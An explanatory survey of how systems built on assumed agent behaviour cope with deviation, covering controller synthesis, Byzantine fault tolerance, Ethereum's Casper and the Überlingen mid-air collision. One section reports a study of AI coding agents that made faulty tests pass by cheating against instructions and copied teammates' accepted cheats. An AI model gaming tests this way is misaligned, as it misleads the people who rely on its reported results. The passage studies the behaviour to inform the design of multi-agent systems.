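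*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) describes a robot controller that can escape its duties by making the assumption they depend on fail. The controller must steer a primary robot back and forth between two corners of a small workspace, assuming that when a secondary robot is next to it and the primary robot stays put, the secondary one will eventually move. In some positions near the top of the workspace, the primary robot can box the secondary one in, which violates the assumption and frees the primary robot from its duties from then on. Ehlers and Raman's tool lists such positions automatically. They changed the assumption so that the secondary robot no longer has to move when it is in the top row, and after that the controller could not force a violation from any position.

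Dewes and Dimitrova's contracts include a general safeguard that no agent can break its own assumption by its choice of output. Other researchers use deterrence. Bloem and colleagues describe "doomsday equilibria", in which every agent reaches its goal if all stick to their strategies. If a group deviates and makes another agent miss its goal, the agents that lost out can then stop the group from reaching its own goals. This threat may discourage a rational agent, but it does not stop a faulty one, and carrying it out after it has failed to deter makes the outcome worse.

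None of the 11 approaches that Bloem and colleagues compared in 2014 met all four aims. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) presents a method that addresses all of them. It defines 14 levels of cooperation, ordered by how much the controller can ensure alone and how much it needs from the environment. At a high level, the controller can enforce both the assumptions and the guarantees by itself. At a lower one, it can enforce neither, but it always leaves open some continuation in which both hold. The controller aims for the highest level available at each moment and moves up when the environment's behaviour makes that possible. A Pressure Plate runner built this way would presumably head for the goal after the first door closed.

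The computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length n of the specification, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, although ordinary synthesis from the same logic has the same worst case. The levels also reflect only whether the guarantees hold, so a controller that misses one deadline ranks no higher than one that misses a thousand.

### Surviving a few violations at a time

Some assumption failures are brief, such as a sensor glitch or a single wrong move. Huang, Schewe and colleagues introduced k-resilience for these cases in *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (2012). A system is k-resilient if it can survive any group of up to k faults and, after a long enough period without faults, can survive up to k more. This cycle can repeat any number of times.

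A k-resilient design must use the pause to restore its ability to tolerate k faults, which a design that only tolerates k faults in total doesn't have to do. For example, a majority vote among 2k + 1 copies of a program is still correct after k copies fail, but if nobody repairs them, one more failure can make it wrong.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a system, such as an aircraft, that runs for 20 hours. Failures occur at random, on average once every 10 hours, and each repair takes 36 seconds. A design that tolerates three failures in total has a 14.3 percent chance of facing more than three in the 20 hours. If the design tolerates three failures in each group instead, the chance that any group exceeds three is about one in 500 million.

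They find the k-resilient states by solving a game between a recovery mechanism and an opponent that injects faults. The algorithm repeatedly deletes states, as Adalat and colleagues' computation of the safe region does. It deletes those from which the mechanism can't guarantee a return to the remaining set despite up to k faults. The running time grows at most in proportion to the number of states, the size of the model and k, so k-resilience takes much less computation than maximal cooperation. The calculation took 135 seconds for an abstract model of an avionics system with eight processors and eight memory modules.

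The definition also applies to contracts if a fault means a violated assumption. In the version Bloem and colleagues describe, the system must keep its guarantees if the environment violates its safety assumptions at most k times between recovery periods. *DCSYNTH* (2017), which presents a tool for constructing controllers and shields, adds a second parameter, b, by defining a recovery period as at least b consecutive steps in which the assumption holds.

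The definition doesn't cover three kinds of violation. First, an agent may deviate more than k times in quick succession, which is unlikely for random faults but easy for an attacker who knows k. Second, an agent may deviate permanently, like a holder that never returns, so the recovery period never comes. Third, some violations cause harm immediately. If agent 2 makes a single wrong choice while agent 1 is choosing 1, the result is (1,1), so the arrangement with the promise isn't even 1-resilient. Huang and colleagues also assume that the system detects faults reliably, an assumption that later sections examine.

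A high k can also be a sign that the specification is missing a requirement. Ehlers and Raman describe a robot that must visit a goal region on request without hitting an obstacle one cell away from it. The specification assumes that the robot moves as the controller commands. They expected the controller to tolerate one wrong movement, but the analysis gave five. The environment could send the robot to the goal only after the controller signalled that it was ready, and the specification didn't require the controller ever to send that signal. The controller could therefore keep the robot away from the obstacle by never signalling. When Ehlers and Raman required it to keep sending the signal, the number fell to one.

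### Recovering after the last violation

A weaker guarantee requires only that a finite number of violations cause a finite number of failures. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) built this requirement into a synthesis tool. Its example is an arbiter that shares one resource between two clients. The arbiter must answer every request with a grant in the next step and must never grant both clients access at once. It assumes that the clients never make requests at the same time.

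If the clients break their contract once, the arbiter can't keep both guarantees. One arbiter that satisfies the plain implication (if the clients keep their contract, the arbiter keeps its guarantees) then never grants another request. The robust version drops one of the two requests, grants the other and carries on as normal.

The robust version is large and slow to construct. The table gives the synthesised arbiter's size, in lines of the hardware language Verilog, and its construction time.

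| Clients | Size, ordinary | Size, robust | Time, ordinary | Time, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 501 | 0.04 s | 0.15 s |
| 5 | 324 | 5,614 | 0.18 s | 11 s |
| 10 | 1,072 | 90,215 | 0.81 s | 58 min |
| 15 | 2,215 | 6.2 million | 3.3 s | 7.3 h |

An arbiter for 15 clients is not a large system, and at 6.2 million lines the robust one is hardly practical.

The definition doesn't limit how many failures may follow a violation or how long recovery may take, although in simulations the arbiters usually made one error or none. It also gives no protection if the violations never stop. These gaps are tolerable for an arbiter, since a client can resend a lost request, but a guarantee that two vehicles never collide is of little use if it still allows a finite number of collisions.

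### Degrees of truth for "always"

Robust linear temporal logic takes the same idea further by grading violations. In ordinary temporal logic, "always p" is simply false whether p fails once or at every step. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022), in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, work with a logic that has five truth values, written as strings of four digits. "Always p" receives the highest value whose condition is met:

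| Value of "always p" | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p holds at every step |
| 0111 | p holds at every step from some point on |
| 0011 | p holds at infinitely many steps |
| 0001 | p holds at least once |
| 0000 | p never holds |

Only 1111 counts as true, and the other values are increasingly serious degrees of falsehood. The implication "if A, then G" has the value 1111 if G's value is at least as high as A's. Otherwise it has the value of G. So if the assumption A is violated slightly, the implication is still true only if the guarantee G is violated no more seriously than A.

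In the example of the two arbiters, let p mean that the clients don't both make a request at the current step, and let q mean that the arbiter breaks no guarantee at that step. The specification is "if always p, then always q". Suppose the clients collide once and then behave properly, still making requests but with pauses between them. Then p holds from some point on, and "always p" has the value 0111.

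The recovering arbiter drops one request and makes no further mistakes, so "always q" also has the value 0111. The implication is therefore 1111, and this arbiter satisfies the specification. The arbiter that locks up breaks its guarantee at every later request and keeps it only during the pauses, so "always q" has the value 0011. This is lower than 0111, so the implication also has the value 0011. In ordinary logic, both arbiters would be correct because the assumption failed.

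In the two-agent game, let p mean that agent 2 chooses 0, and let q mean that the pair (1,1) doesn't occur. Suppose agent 2 chooses 1 exactly once, while agent 1 is also choosing 1. By the same calculation, "always p" and "always q" both have the value 0111, so "always p implies always q" is fully true even though the forbidden pair has occurred. The grades are also coarse, because one failure and a million failures both give 0111 as long as they eventually stop.

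Earlier synthesis methods for this logic aimed for a fixed truth value, and the resulting strategies did not have to do better if the environment was less hostile than the worst case. Nayak and colleagues therefore construct adaptive strategies, which detect when a move by the environment makes a higher value possible and then switch to achieving it. They also define strongly adaptive strategies, designed to give the environment as many chances as possible to make such moves, but these don't always exist. The computing time is again doubly exponential in the worst case, so in this sense the five truth values add little to the time ordinary synthesis takes.

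### Replacing the broken assumption

If an assumption keeps failing, it was probably wrong, and the designer may do better to change it. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) presents a program that does this automatically. It takes a run in which the assumption failed and searches for a weaker assumption that the run satisfies. It weakens the guarantees only if no controller could keep them under the weaker assumption.

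Georgescu and colleagues' main example is another arbiter for two clients, this time with a lock. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but it may not grant access to anyone while the lock is on. The original assumption was that the lock is never on. After a run in which the arbiter was locked, an earlier repair method deleted both this assumption and the rule against granting access under lock, so the repaired arbiter could ignore the lock altogether. They point out that a much milder repair would replace "the arbiter is always unlocked" with "the arbiter is unlocked infinitely often". All the guarantees then survive, because the arbiter can wait until the lock comes off.

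In all five case studies, the method found repairs that preserved every original guarantee. This works for the arbiter because it only has to grant each request eventually, with no deadline. If it had to grant each request in the next step, a single locked step could make it miss one, and the weaker assumption would not be enough. The repair comes too late for the run that revealed the problem, and the new assumption can also fail, for instance if somebody locks the arbiter and never unlocks it.

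## How many agents may deviate, and which ones, before safety fails?

Recovery and repair begin after a violation. A designer will also want to know beforehand which deviations the system can withstand, and can specify this either by naming the agents that may deviate or by limiting how many may.

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, define both versions. They describe the rules of a system as a set of forbidden moves, each of which belongs to one agent. A deviating agent may make any move that is physically possible. They call a group of agents a coalition and define two properties of a coalition C:

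- C is sufficient if the objective holds whenever every member of C complies, whether or not the other agents do.
- C is necessary if the objective holds only when every member of C complies.

### One printer, two scanners, three PCs

Their example is a computer room at a conference. Four agents share the equipment, and each needs certain items at the same time.

| Agent | Printer (1 available) | Scanner (2 available) | PC (3 available) |
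|---|---|---|---|
| a | needs | | needs |
| b | needs | needs | |
| c | | needs | needs |
| d | | needs | |

The agents act in turn. They all follow some basic rules, such as taking at most one new item per turn and never taking an item they don't need. They may break one other rule, which requires an agent holding everything it needs to give it all back on its next turn. The objective is that at every point in the run, each agent will eventually hold everything it needs.

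Agents a and b are both necessary because there is only one printer. If either ignores the rule, it can keep the printer forever, and the other never gets a turn.

But a and b alone are not sufficient. Suppose a takes a PC, b takes the printer, and c and d take one scanner each. If c and d never return the scanners, b waits forever. Only one of them needs to comply, because b can then use the returned scanner. The sufficient coalitions are therefore {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and all four agents together.

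This objective is a liveness property, because however long agent a has kept the printer, a might still return it. The analysis also applies to safety because the model has a finite number of states. If an agent could wait for more steps than there are states, the run would visit some state twice during the wait and could repeat that loop for ever. So a coalition that guarantees the items eventually also guarantees them within a fixed number of steps. Adding that number to the objective as a deadline makes it a safety property, and the same coalitions are still sufficient.

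### Counting agents instead of naming them

Designers often prefer a number to a list of names. Ågotnes and colleagues define the resilience of a system as the largest number of agents that can deviate, whichever they are, without the objective failing. They work out three versions of the example:

| Version | Who must comply | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| all four agents, needs as above | a, b and at least one of c and d | 0 |
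| a has left | any two of b, c and d | 1 |
| all four agents, each needs only a PC | any two | 2 |

They also call a system k-robust if the objective holds exactly when at least k agents comply. Because k counts complying agents rather than deviating ones, the last two versions are both 2-robust, although one tolerates a single deviating agent and the other tolerates two. The original version is not k-robust for any k, since three complying agents are enough only if a and b are among them.

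A single number doesn't show which agents' deviations are fatal. The original version has a resilience of 0 because a deviation by a alone is fatal, yet the system tolerates a deviation by c alone or d alone. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore also allow logical formulas that describe which agents must comply. For this version, the formula is "a and b, and (c or d)". Many engineering arguments have a similar form, for instance that a plant will not overheat as long as one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Formulas can express any pattern of this kind, but their length may grow exponentially with the number of agents.

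The same definitions apply to Adalat and colleagues' two-agent game, in which only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. If agent 2 has promised always to choose 0, its compliance is both necessary and sufficient for safety, and agent 1's compliance makes no difference because agent 1 has no forbidden moves. If both agents are cautious instead, either agent's compliance is sufficient and neither's is necessary.

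The arrangement with the promise therefore has a resilience of 0. A designer who trusts one agent more than the other should get the promise from that agent, provided the team can do without the safe pair that promise rules out.

### Why safety objectives are easier to check

For one fixed set of complying agents, a computer can check whether the objective holds in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the set to be sufficient, the objective must also hold for every larger coalition containing it, and the number of these can double with each extra agent. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that checking sufficiency is co-NP-complete in general. Finding one such coalition for which the objective fails shows that the set is not sufficient, but no known method always settles the question in polynomial time.

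For objectives that must hold on every run, a single check is enough. When another agent starts to comply, this only removes possible moves from the system, and so only removes runs. If every run met the objective before, every remaining run still does. This applies to all safety properties and to the liveness objective in the printer example.

The shortcut fails for objectives that require some run to exist. For example, the odd objective "it is possible that b waits for ever" holds if only b complies, but not if a and c also comply, because their compliance removes the runs in which b waits for ever.

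Checking necessity is also co-NP-complete in general but easy for objectives that must hold on every run. For these objectives, an agent is necessary exactly when the objective fails with every other agent complying, so n agents require only n checks. Computing resilience directly still takes a lot of work. The obvious way to check whether every group of 20 agents out of 40 is sufficient has to try about 138 billion groups. Under standard assumptions, it is harder still to decide whether some set of rules would make a given group of reliable agents sufficient.

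Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak (2014), in *Big, but not unruly*, show that such questions become tractable when the agents are interchangeable, so that only the number of agents choosing each action affects the result. For a fixed number of actions, the time needed to answer them grows polynomially with the number of agents.

Which agents comply can still matter. In their example, scaled here to 100 agents, each agent works on one of two tasks. One task needs between 80 and 90 workers and the other between 20 and 60, so both succeed only if the split is exactly 80 to 20. Suppose 60 agents can see what the others choose and adjust. If the other 40 are free to choose, they may all pick the smaller task, and the larger one fails. If a rule binds 20 of those 40 to the larger task, the 60 can compensate for anything the remaining 20 do, so the design tolerates deviation by those 20 agents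 but not by any others.

### When the deviating agent can lie

So far, a deviating agent could only make bad moves, but in many systems it can also mislead the others. Suppose a coordinator in the two-agent game announces which agent has promised to choose 0. A dishonest coordinator could tell each agent that the other has made the promise. Both would then choose 1, resulting in (1,1) even though both did as they were told.

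Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, study this kind of deception. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants, who can exchange messages. Some of these agents may be Byzantine, meaning that they may do anything, including telling different agents different things. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All complying lieutenants follow the same order.
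- If the commander complies, every complying lieutenant follows the commander's order.

(Lamport chose the story for publicity. Lamport's own note on the paper explains that another problem in computing had become famous because it came with a story about philosophers at a table.)

With three agents and unsigned messages, one Byzantine agent is enough to make the problem unsolvable. The argument compares two situations as they appear to lieutenant 1:

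1. The commander complies and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is Byzantine and tells lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander complied.
2. The commander is Byzantine and sends "attack" to lieutenant 1 but "retreat" to lieutenant 2. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has now received exactly the same messages as in the other situation, so it attacks again.

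By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must retreat in the second situation, since it received "retreat" from the commander and heard "attack" from lieutenant 1. The two complying lieutenants therefore act differently, which breaks the requirement that they follow the same order. Further messages don't help if the Byzantine agent keeps them consistent with its earlier ones. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such algorithms are unusually error-prone, and refer readers to an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.

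The result extends to larger groups. Suppose 3f agents could tolerate f Byzantine ones. Three computers could then each simulate f of these agents. If one computer were Byzantine, at most f simulated agents would be, and the supposed method would handle them. But three computers would then tolerate one Byzantine computer, which is impossible. So with unsigned messages, n agents can tolerate f Byzantine agents only if

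n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four agents are enough to tolerate one Byzantine agent (f = 1). The commander sends its order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three values. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two correct values each. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants follow the protocol, so they end up with the same three values and the same majority. Larger groups need many more messages. With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, the last round alone can take 3,024 messages.

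Unlike the lieutenants, the agents in the game can stay safe when the coordinator lies, because they can both choose 0 whenever the reports conflict. But this rule also lets agent 2 stop agent 1 from using a freedom it really has, by lying. Three agents cannot have both protection from lies and the full benefit of honest announcements.

### Signatures, delays and the one-third limit

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit for this problem, so Lamport and colleagues' algorithm works for any number of Byzantine agents. If a Byzantine commander signs two different orders, the two lieutenants show them to each other and learn that the commander lied. They then apply the same fixed rule to the same pair of orders, so they reach the same decision.

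How many agents may deviate also depends on timing. Agents must be able to tell when a message is missing, which requires a known maximum delay and closely synchronised clocks. Without a known maximum delay, they can't tell whether a silent agent is deviating or just slow, and the one-third limit applies again, even with signatures.

The reason lies in how groups of voters overlap. Suppose a decision requires votes from a certain number of agents, called a quorum. To keep working when f agents are silent, the system must accept a quorum of n − f. Any two quorums of this size share at least

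(n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f agents.

If every agent in the overlap is Byzantine, they can vote for two conflicting decisions. To prevent this, the overlap must contain more than f agents, so n − 2f > f, which again gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

The limit on faulty agents comes from requiring both safety and progress. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, state the general trade-off for networks where messages eventually start arriving promptly, but nobody knows when. A protocol can prevent conflicting decisions whenever the fraction of faulty agents is below α, and keep making decisions whenever it is below β, if and only if α + 2β ≤ 1. Setting both to one third gives the usual limit. A designer who needs progress only when fewer than 10 percent of agents are faulty can have safety whenever fewer than 80 percent are.

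### What remains beyond the threshold

An ordinary threshold theorem guarantees nothing once too many agents deviate. For this case, some protocols add a guarantee called accountable safety, which means that if conflicting decisions occur, the records prove who caused them.

Buterin and Griffith (2017), in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, designed such a protocol for Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Each voter, called a validator, locks up a deposit, and its vote counts in proportion to that deposit. Validators vote on checkpoints, which are regularly spaced entries in the ledger. A checkpoint's height is its position in the sequence, and two checkpoints conflict if they belong to different branches.

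Each signed vote names an earlier checkpoint as its source and a later one as its target. If validators with at least two thirds of all deposits cast the same vote, it creates a link between the two. A checkpoint is justified if a chain of links reaches it from the start of the ledger. It becomes final if there is also a link from it to a checkpoint directly after it. Validators must obey two rules:

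- Never cast two different votes whose targets have the same height.
- Never cast a vote that encloses another of your own votes, starting below its source and ending above its target.

A validator that breaks either rule loses its entire deposit. To see why conflicting final checkpoints expose at least a third of the validators by deposit, take any two links. Each has the support of at least two thirds, so the supporters overlap in at least

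2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3.

With 90 equal validators, each link has at least 60 supporters, so at least 30 validators supported both. It remains to show that two conflicting final checkpoints always involve two links that no validator may support together.

If the checkpoints have the same height, the links leading to them have the same target height, so everyone in the overlap broke the rule against double votes. Otherwise, let A be the lower checkpoint, at height h, and B the higher one. Since A is final, a link leads from A to a checkpoint at height h + 1. A chain of links leads from the start of the ledger to B. If that chain includes a checkpoint at height h or h + 1, two different links again have the same target height. If it skips both heights, one of its links starts below h and ends above h + 1. That link encloses the link from A, so everyone who supported both broke the rule against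 enclosing votes.

*Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) reports that other researchers have checked the accountable-safety proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

A protocol can tolerate faults without being able to identify the agents responsible for them. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares protocols for 3t + 1 agents that are all safe as long as at most t deviate. When more than t but at most 2t agents deviate and cause a conflict in a signed version of the PBFT protocol, the records of one honest agent are enough to identify at least t + 1 of them.

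Another version of PBFT authenticates messages with codes made from a key that the sender and receiver share. Because the receiver could have made the code itself, the code can't prove to an outsider who sent the message, so no culprit can be identified. In one version of the HotStuff protocol, only a single culprit can be identified because votes leave out one piece of information. Tests that keep the number of deviating agents below the threshold would not reveal these differences. If more than 2t agents deviate, even signed PBFT can't guarantee proof against any of them.

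Proof of guilt does not ensure punishment either. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) describes attackers who withdraw their deposits before misusing their old voting rights, which leaves nothing to confiscate. It adds that Ethereum's recovery from a major violation often relies on the participants agreeing among themselves what to do.

Conflicting checkpoints can also become final without anyone breaking a rule. If more than a third of the validators are unreachable, no checkpoint can become final. Ethereum therefore gradually reduces the deposits of inactive validators until the active ones again hold two thirds. Buterin and Griffith acknowledge that if the network splits, each side will treat the other as inactive. Each side can eventually reach two thirds of the deposits by its own count, so the two groups of voters no longer need to overlap.

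Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni (2024), in *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS*, calculated that with only honest validators, this takes 4,686 voting periods, or about three weeks. A split that long is unlikely, but the result shows that a mechanism for restoring progress can undermine the assumption behind a safety proof.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden study how much damage a group of attackers can do when it is larger than a protocol tolerates. They extend accountable protocols with a recovery procedure that removes agents proved guilty and restarts from an agreed record. For protocols with the usual one-third limit, attackers can cause at most one conflict if they control less than 5/9 of the agents, and at most two if they control less than 2/3.

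The 5/9 figure matches a simple calculation. The first conflict exposes a third of all agents as attackers, and removing them leaves 2/3. Attackers who started with 5/9 have 2/9 left, which is exactly a third of the remaining agents. The guarantee requires a known limit on message delays around the time of the attack, and recovery cancels some recent transactions. Like the graded guarantees in the previous section, this guarantee suits harms that people can undo.

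### Do agents deviate independently?

A threshold does not indicate how likely the number of deviating agents is to stay below it. Theorems in the Byzantine model hold even if these agents coordinate perfectly. Designers often choose a threshold by assuming that deviations are rare and unrelated, but these assumptions can be wrong.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests how AI agents influence one another. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The experiments used six commercial models, but about 80 percent of the agents ran on one of them, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

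Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

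In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check marked submissions as accepted if they passed the visible tests, including those that passed by cheating.

In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that work passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

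The record had an even larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Given these figures, a designer who assumes that agents cheat independently could be badly misled. A team of 16 can tolerate five Byzantine agents under the formula n ≥ 3f + 1. If each agent cheated independently with a probability of 4 percent, six or more would cheat in about one in 43,000 cases. With a probability of 94 percent, almost the whole team would cheat. Vaid's teams did not run a Byzantine protocol, so this only illustrates how one accepted cheat can lead to far more cheaters than a threshold tolerates.

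Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the record marked it as accepted.

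Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but only to 12 percent when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 percent of cases, and the rest in 2 percent.

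That last comparison probably overstates imitation somewhat, because neighbours worked on the same problem and agents may cheat more on some problems than on others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

A formal contract such as a mask specifies exactly which actions an agent may take. Vaid's rule was an instruction in ordinary language, so deciding whether a program broke it required judgment. A detection program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models then reviewed them without being told the experimental condition. Vaid counted as honest a general formula that happened to fit the visible tests.

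The agents' duties also didn't depend on one another. In an assume-guarantee contract, one agent's breach can release another from its guarantee. Here the rule applied whatever the teammates did, so every agent that copied a cheat also broke the rule. No teammate's safety relied on the rule, so the study is evidence about how many agents may deviate together, but not about the harm that follows.

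One practical response is to assume that all agents running the same model may deviate together, and to check whether the remaining agents form a sufficient coalition. In a team of 16 with four agents on each of four models, all the agents on one model could deviate without exceeding the team's limit of five. With eight agents on each of two models, one model's agents would exceed that limit.

Mixing models protects against faults that only one model has, but less well against imitation. In Vaid's experiments, the other OpenAI models and two open models also copied accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Yet Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A designer who wants to rely on one model's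 compliance would need to test it in the setting where it will work.

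## What happens in air and road traffic when someone breaks the assumed rule?

Pilots and drivers depend on strangers to follow rules, some of which are precise enough to analyse as contracts. For aircraft, there are also records of how often crews break these rules and what happened when they did.

### Two aircraft, two opposite orders

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) as a last defence in case air traffic control fails to keep them apart. Each aircraft's unit sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply. It uses the replies to work out where the others are and, once a second, how long until each is at its closest. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew when 48 seconds are left. If the conflict persists at 35 seconds, it issues an order called a resolution advisory. These orders concern only vertical movement. For instance, "climb,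 climb" means climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot should start the manoeuvre within five seconds.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio to choose opposite directions, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each instruction works as long as the other aircraft doesn't go the same way. This is much like the promise in the two-agent game, except that the units assign the promises during each encounter, seconds before they are needed.

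If one crew ignores its order and stays level, the other aircraft still moves away from it, and the gap grows to perhaps half of what the system was designed to produce. Doing the opposite of the order can be worse than ignoring it, because both aircraft then move in the same direction and the gap may not grow at all.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

That night, a Tupolev passenger jet from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft from Bergamo to Brussels were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed almost at right angles. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders, the cockpit voice recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS unit.

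The control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. Only one controller was on duty because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the computers, so the visual collision warning was unavailable and the direct telephone lines were off. The controller also had to guide a delayed Airbus, using a second screen and radio frequency. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich eleven times.

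| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alert: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS alert: "traffic, traffic" | 18 km |
| 21:34:49 | controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | | 16 km |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders "climb"; the crew starts to descend | TCAS orders "descend"; the crew obeys about two seconds later | 13 km |
| 21:35:03 | controller repeats the instruction to descend | descending | 11 km |
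| 21:35:10 | descending | TCAS orders a faster descent; the crew obeys | 8 km |
| 21:35:19 | descending | crew reports "TCAS descent" to Zurich | 5 km |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb; the crew keeps descending | descending | 3 km |
| 21:35:32 | collision at 34,890 feet | collision at 34,890 feet | 0 |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the order, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back briefly, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also said the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was on the left.

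A simulation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the original orders would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. A rough estimate from the recorded data puts the Boeing about 700 feet below the Tupolev when their paths crossed if the Tupolev had stayed level. This assumes that the Boeing, which took about 12 seconds to reach the ordered descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, had continued at that rate.

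The Tupolev's crew had, in effect, two contracts, one with the controller and one with the other aircraft, and the rules did not clearly establish which came first. The aircraft's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS order, but it also described looking out and correctly following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, although it also required pilots to follow TCAS orders. The rules of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, left pilots to use their best judgement. The BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

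The controller's own contract depended on reports from the pilots. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. But the Tupolev's crew didn't report their TCAS order, and the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, in a message the controller did not hear. The equipment could have sent the orders to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function.

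### Why the system did not change its orders

TCAS version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, could reverse its orders during an encounter. Earlier versions could do so only when the other aircraft had no TCAS, because their designers assumed that the crews of two equipped aircraft would both obey. Chludzinski (2009) reports in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* that this assumption was false. The report was written for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop and test TCAS.

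At Überlingen, a reversal would have helped. The units had ordered the Boeing to descend because it was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev. But the Tupolev initially descended faster, and about 14 seconds after the orders it was the lower of the two. From then on, the Boeing would have been better off climbing, but its crew obeyed the order to descend faster and caught up with the Tupolev.

According to the BFU, version 7.0 could reverse an order only if all of these conditions held:

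- The predicted gap at the closest point was larger in the new direction than in the old one, and larger than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had passed since the first order.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.

The two aircraft stayed less than 100 feet apart in height as they descended, so the conditions were never all met. The designers had made the conditions strict because pilots would lose trust in a system that often changed its instructions. But this strictness kept the system from changing them in just the situation that a contrary response tends to produce.

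In encounters of this type, the unit with the lower transponder address also took priority in choosing the directions, which could prevent the complying aircraft from starting a reversal. At Überlingen, the Tupolev had the lower address.

The weakness was known before the accident. Lincoln Laboratory had raised concerns about the reversal logic in 1999, too late to change version 7.0, and a European monitoring project had described the problem in April 2000. Engineers had also developed a correction, called CP112. In EUROCONTROL's simulation of the collision, the corrected system reversed its orders and kept the aircraft far enough apart, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed the new order.

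The correction took much longer to enter service. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), European rules required the revised version in new aircraft from March 2012 and in existing ones by December 2015. The second deadline came 15 years after the first European description of the problem. The same overview lists the old logic as a contributory factor in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan, as well.

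### How version 7.1 infers that a pilot has not complied

The revised system compares the aircraft's movement with the order, regardless of why the crew is deviating or whether it means to. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) describes the principle behind the correction, which is that the conditions for considering a reversal become easier to meet when the equipment on board one aircraft detects a manoeuvre opposite to its order.

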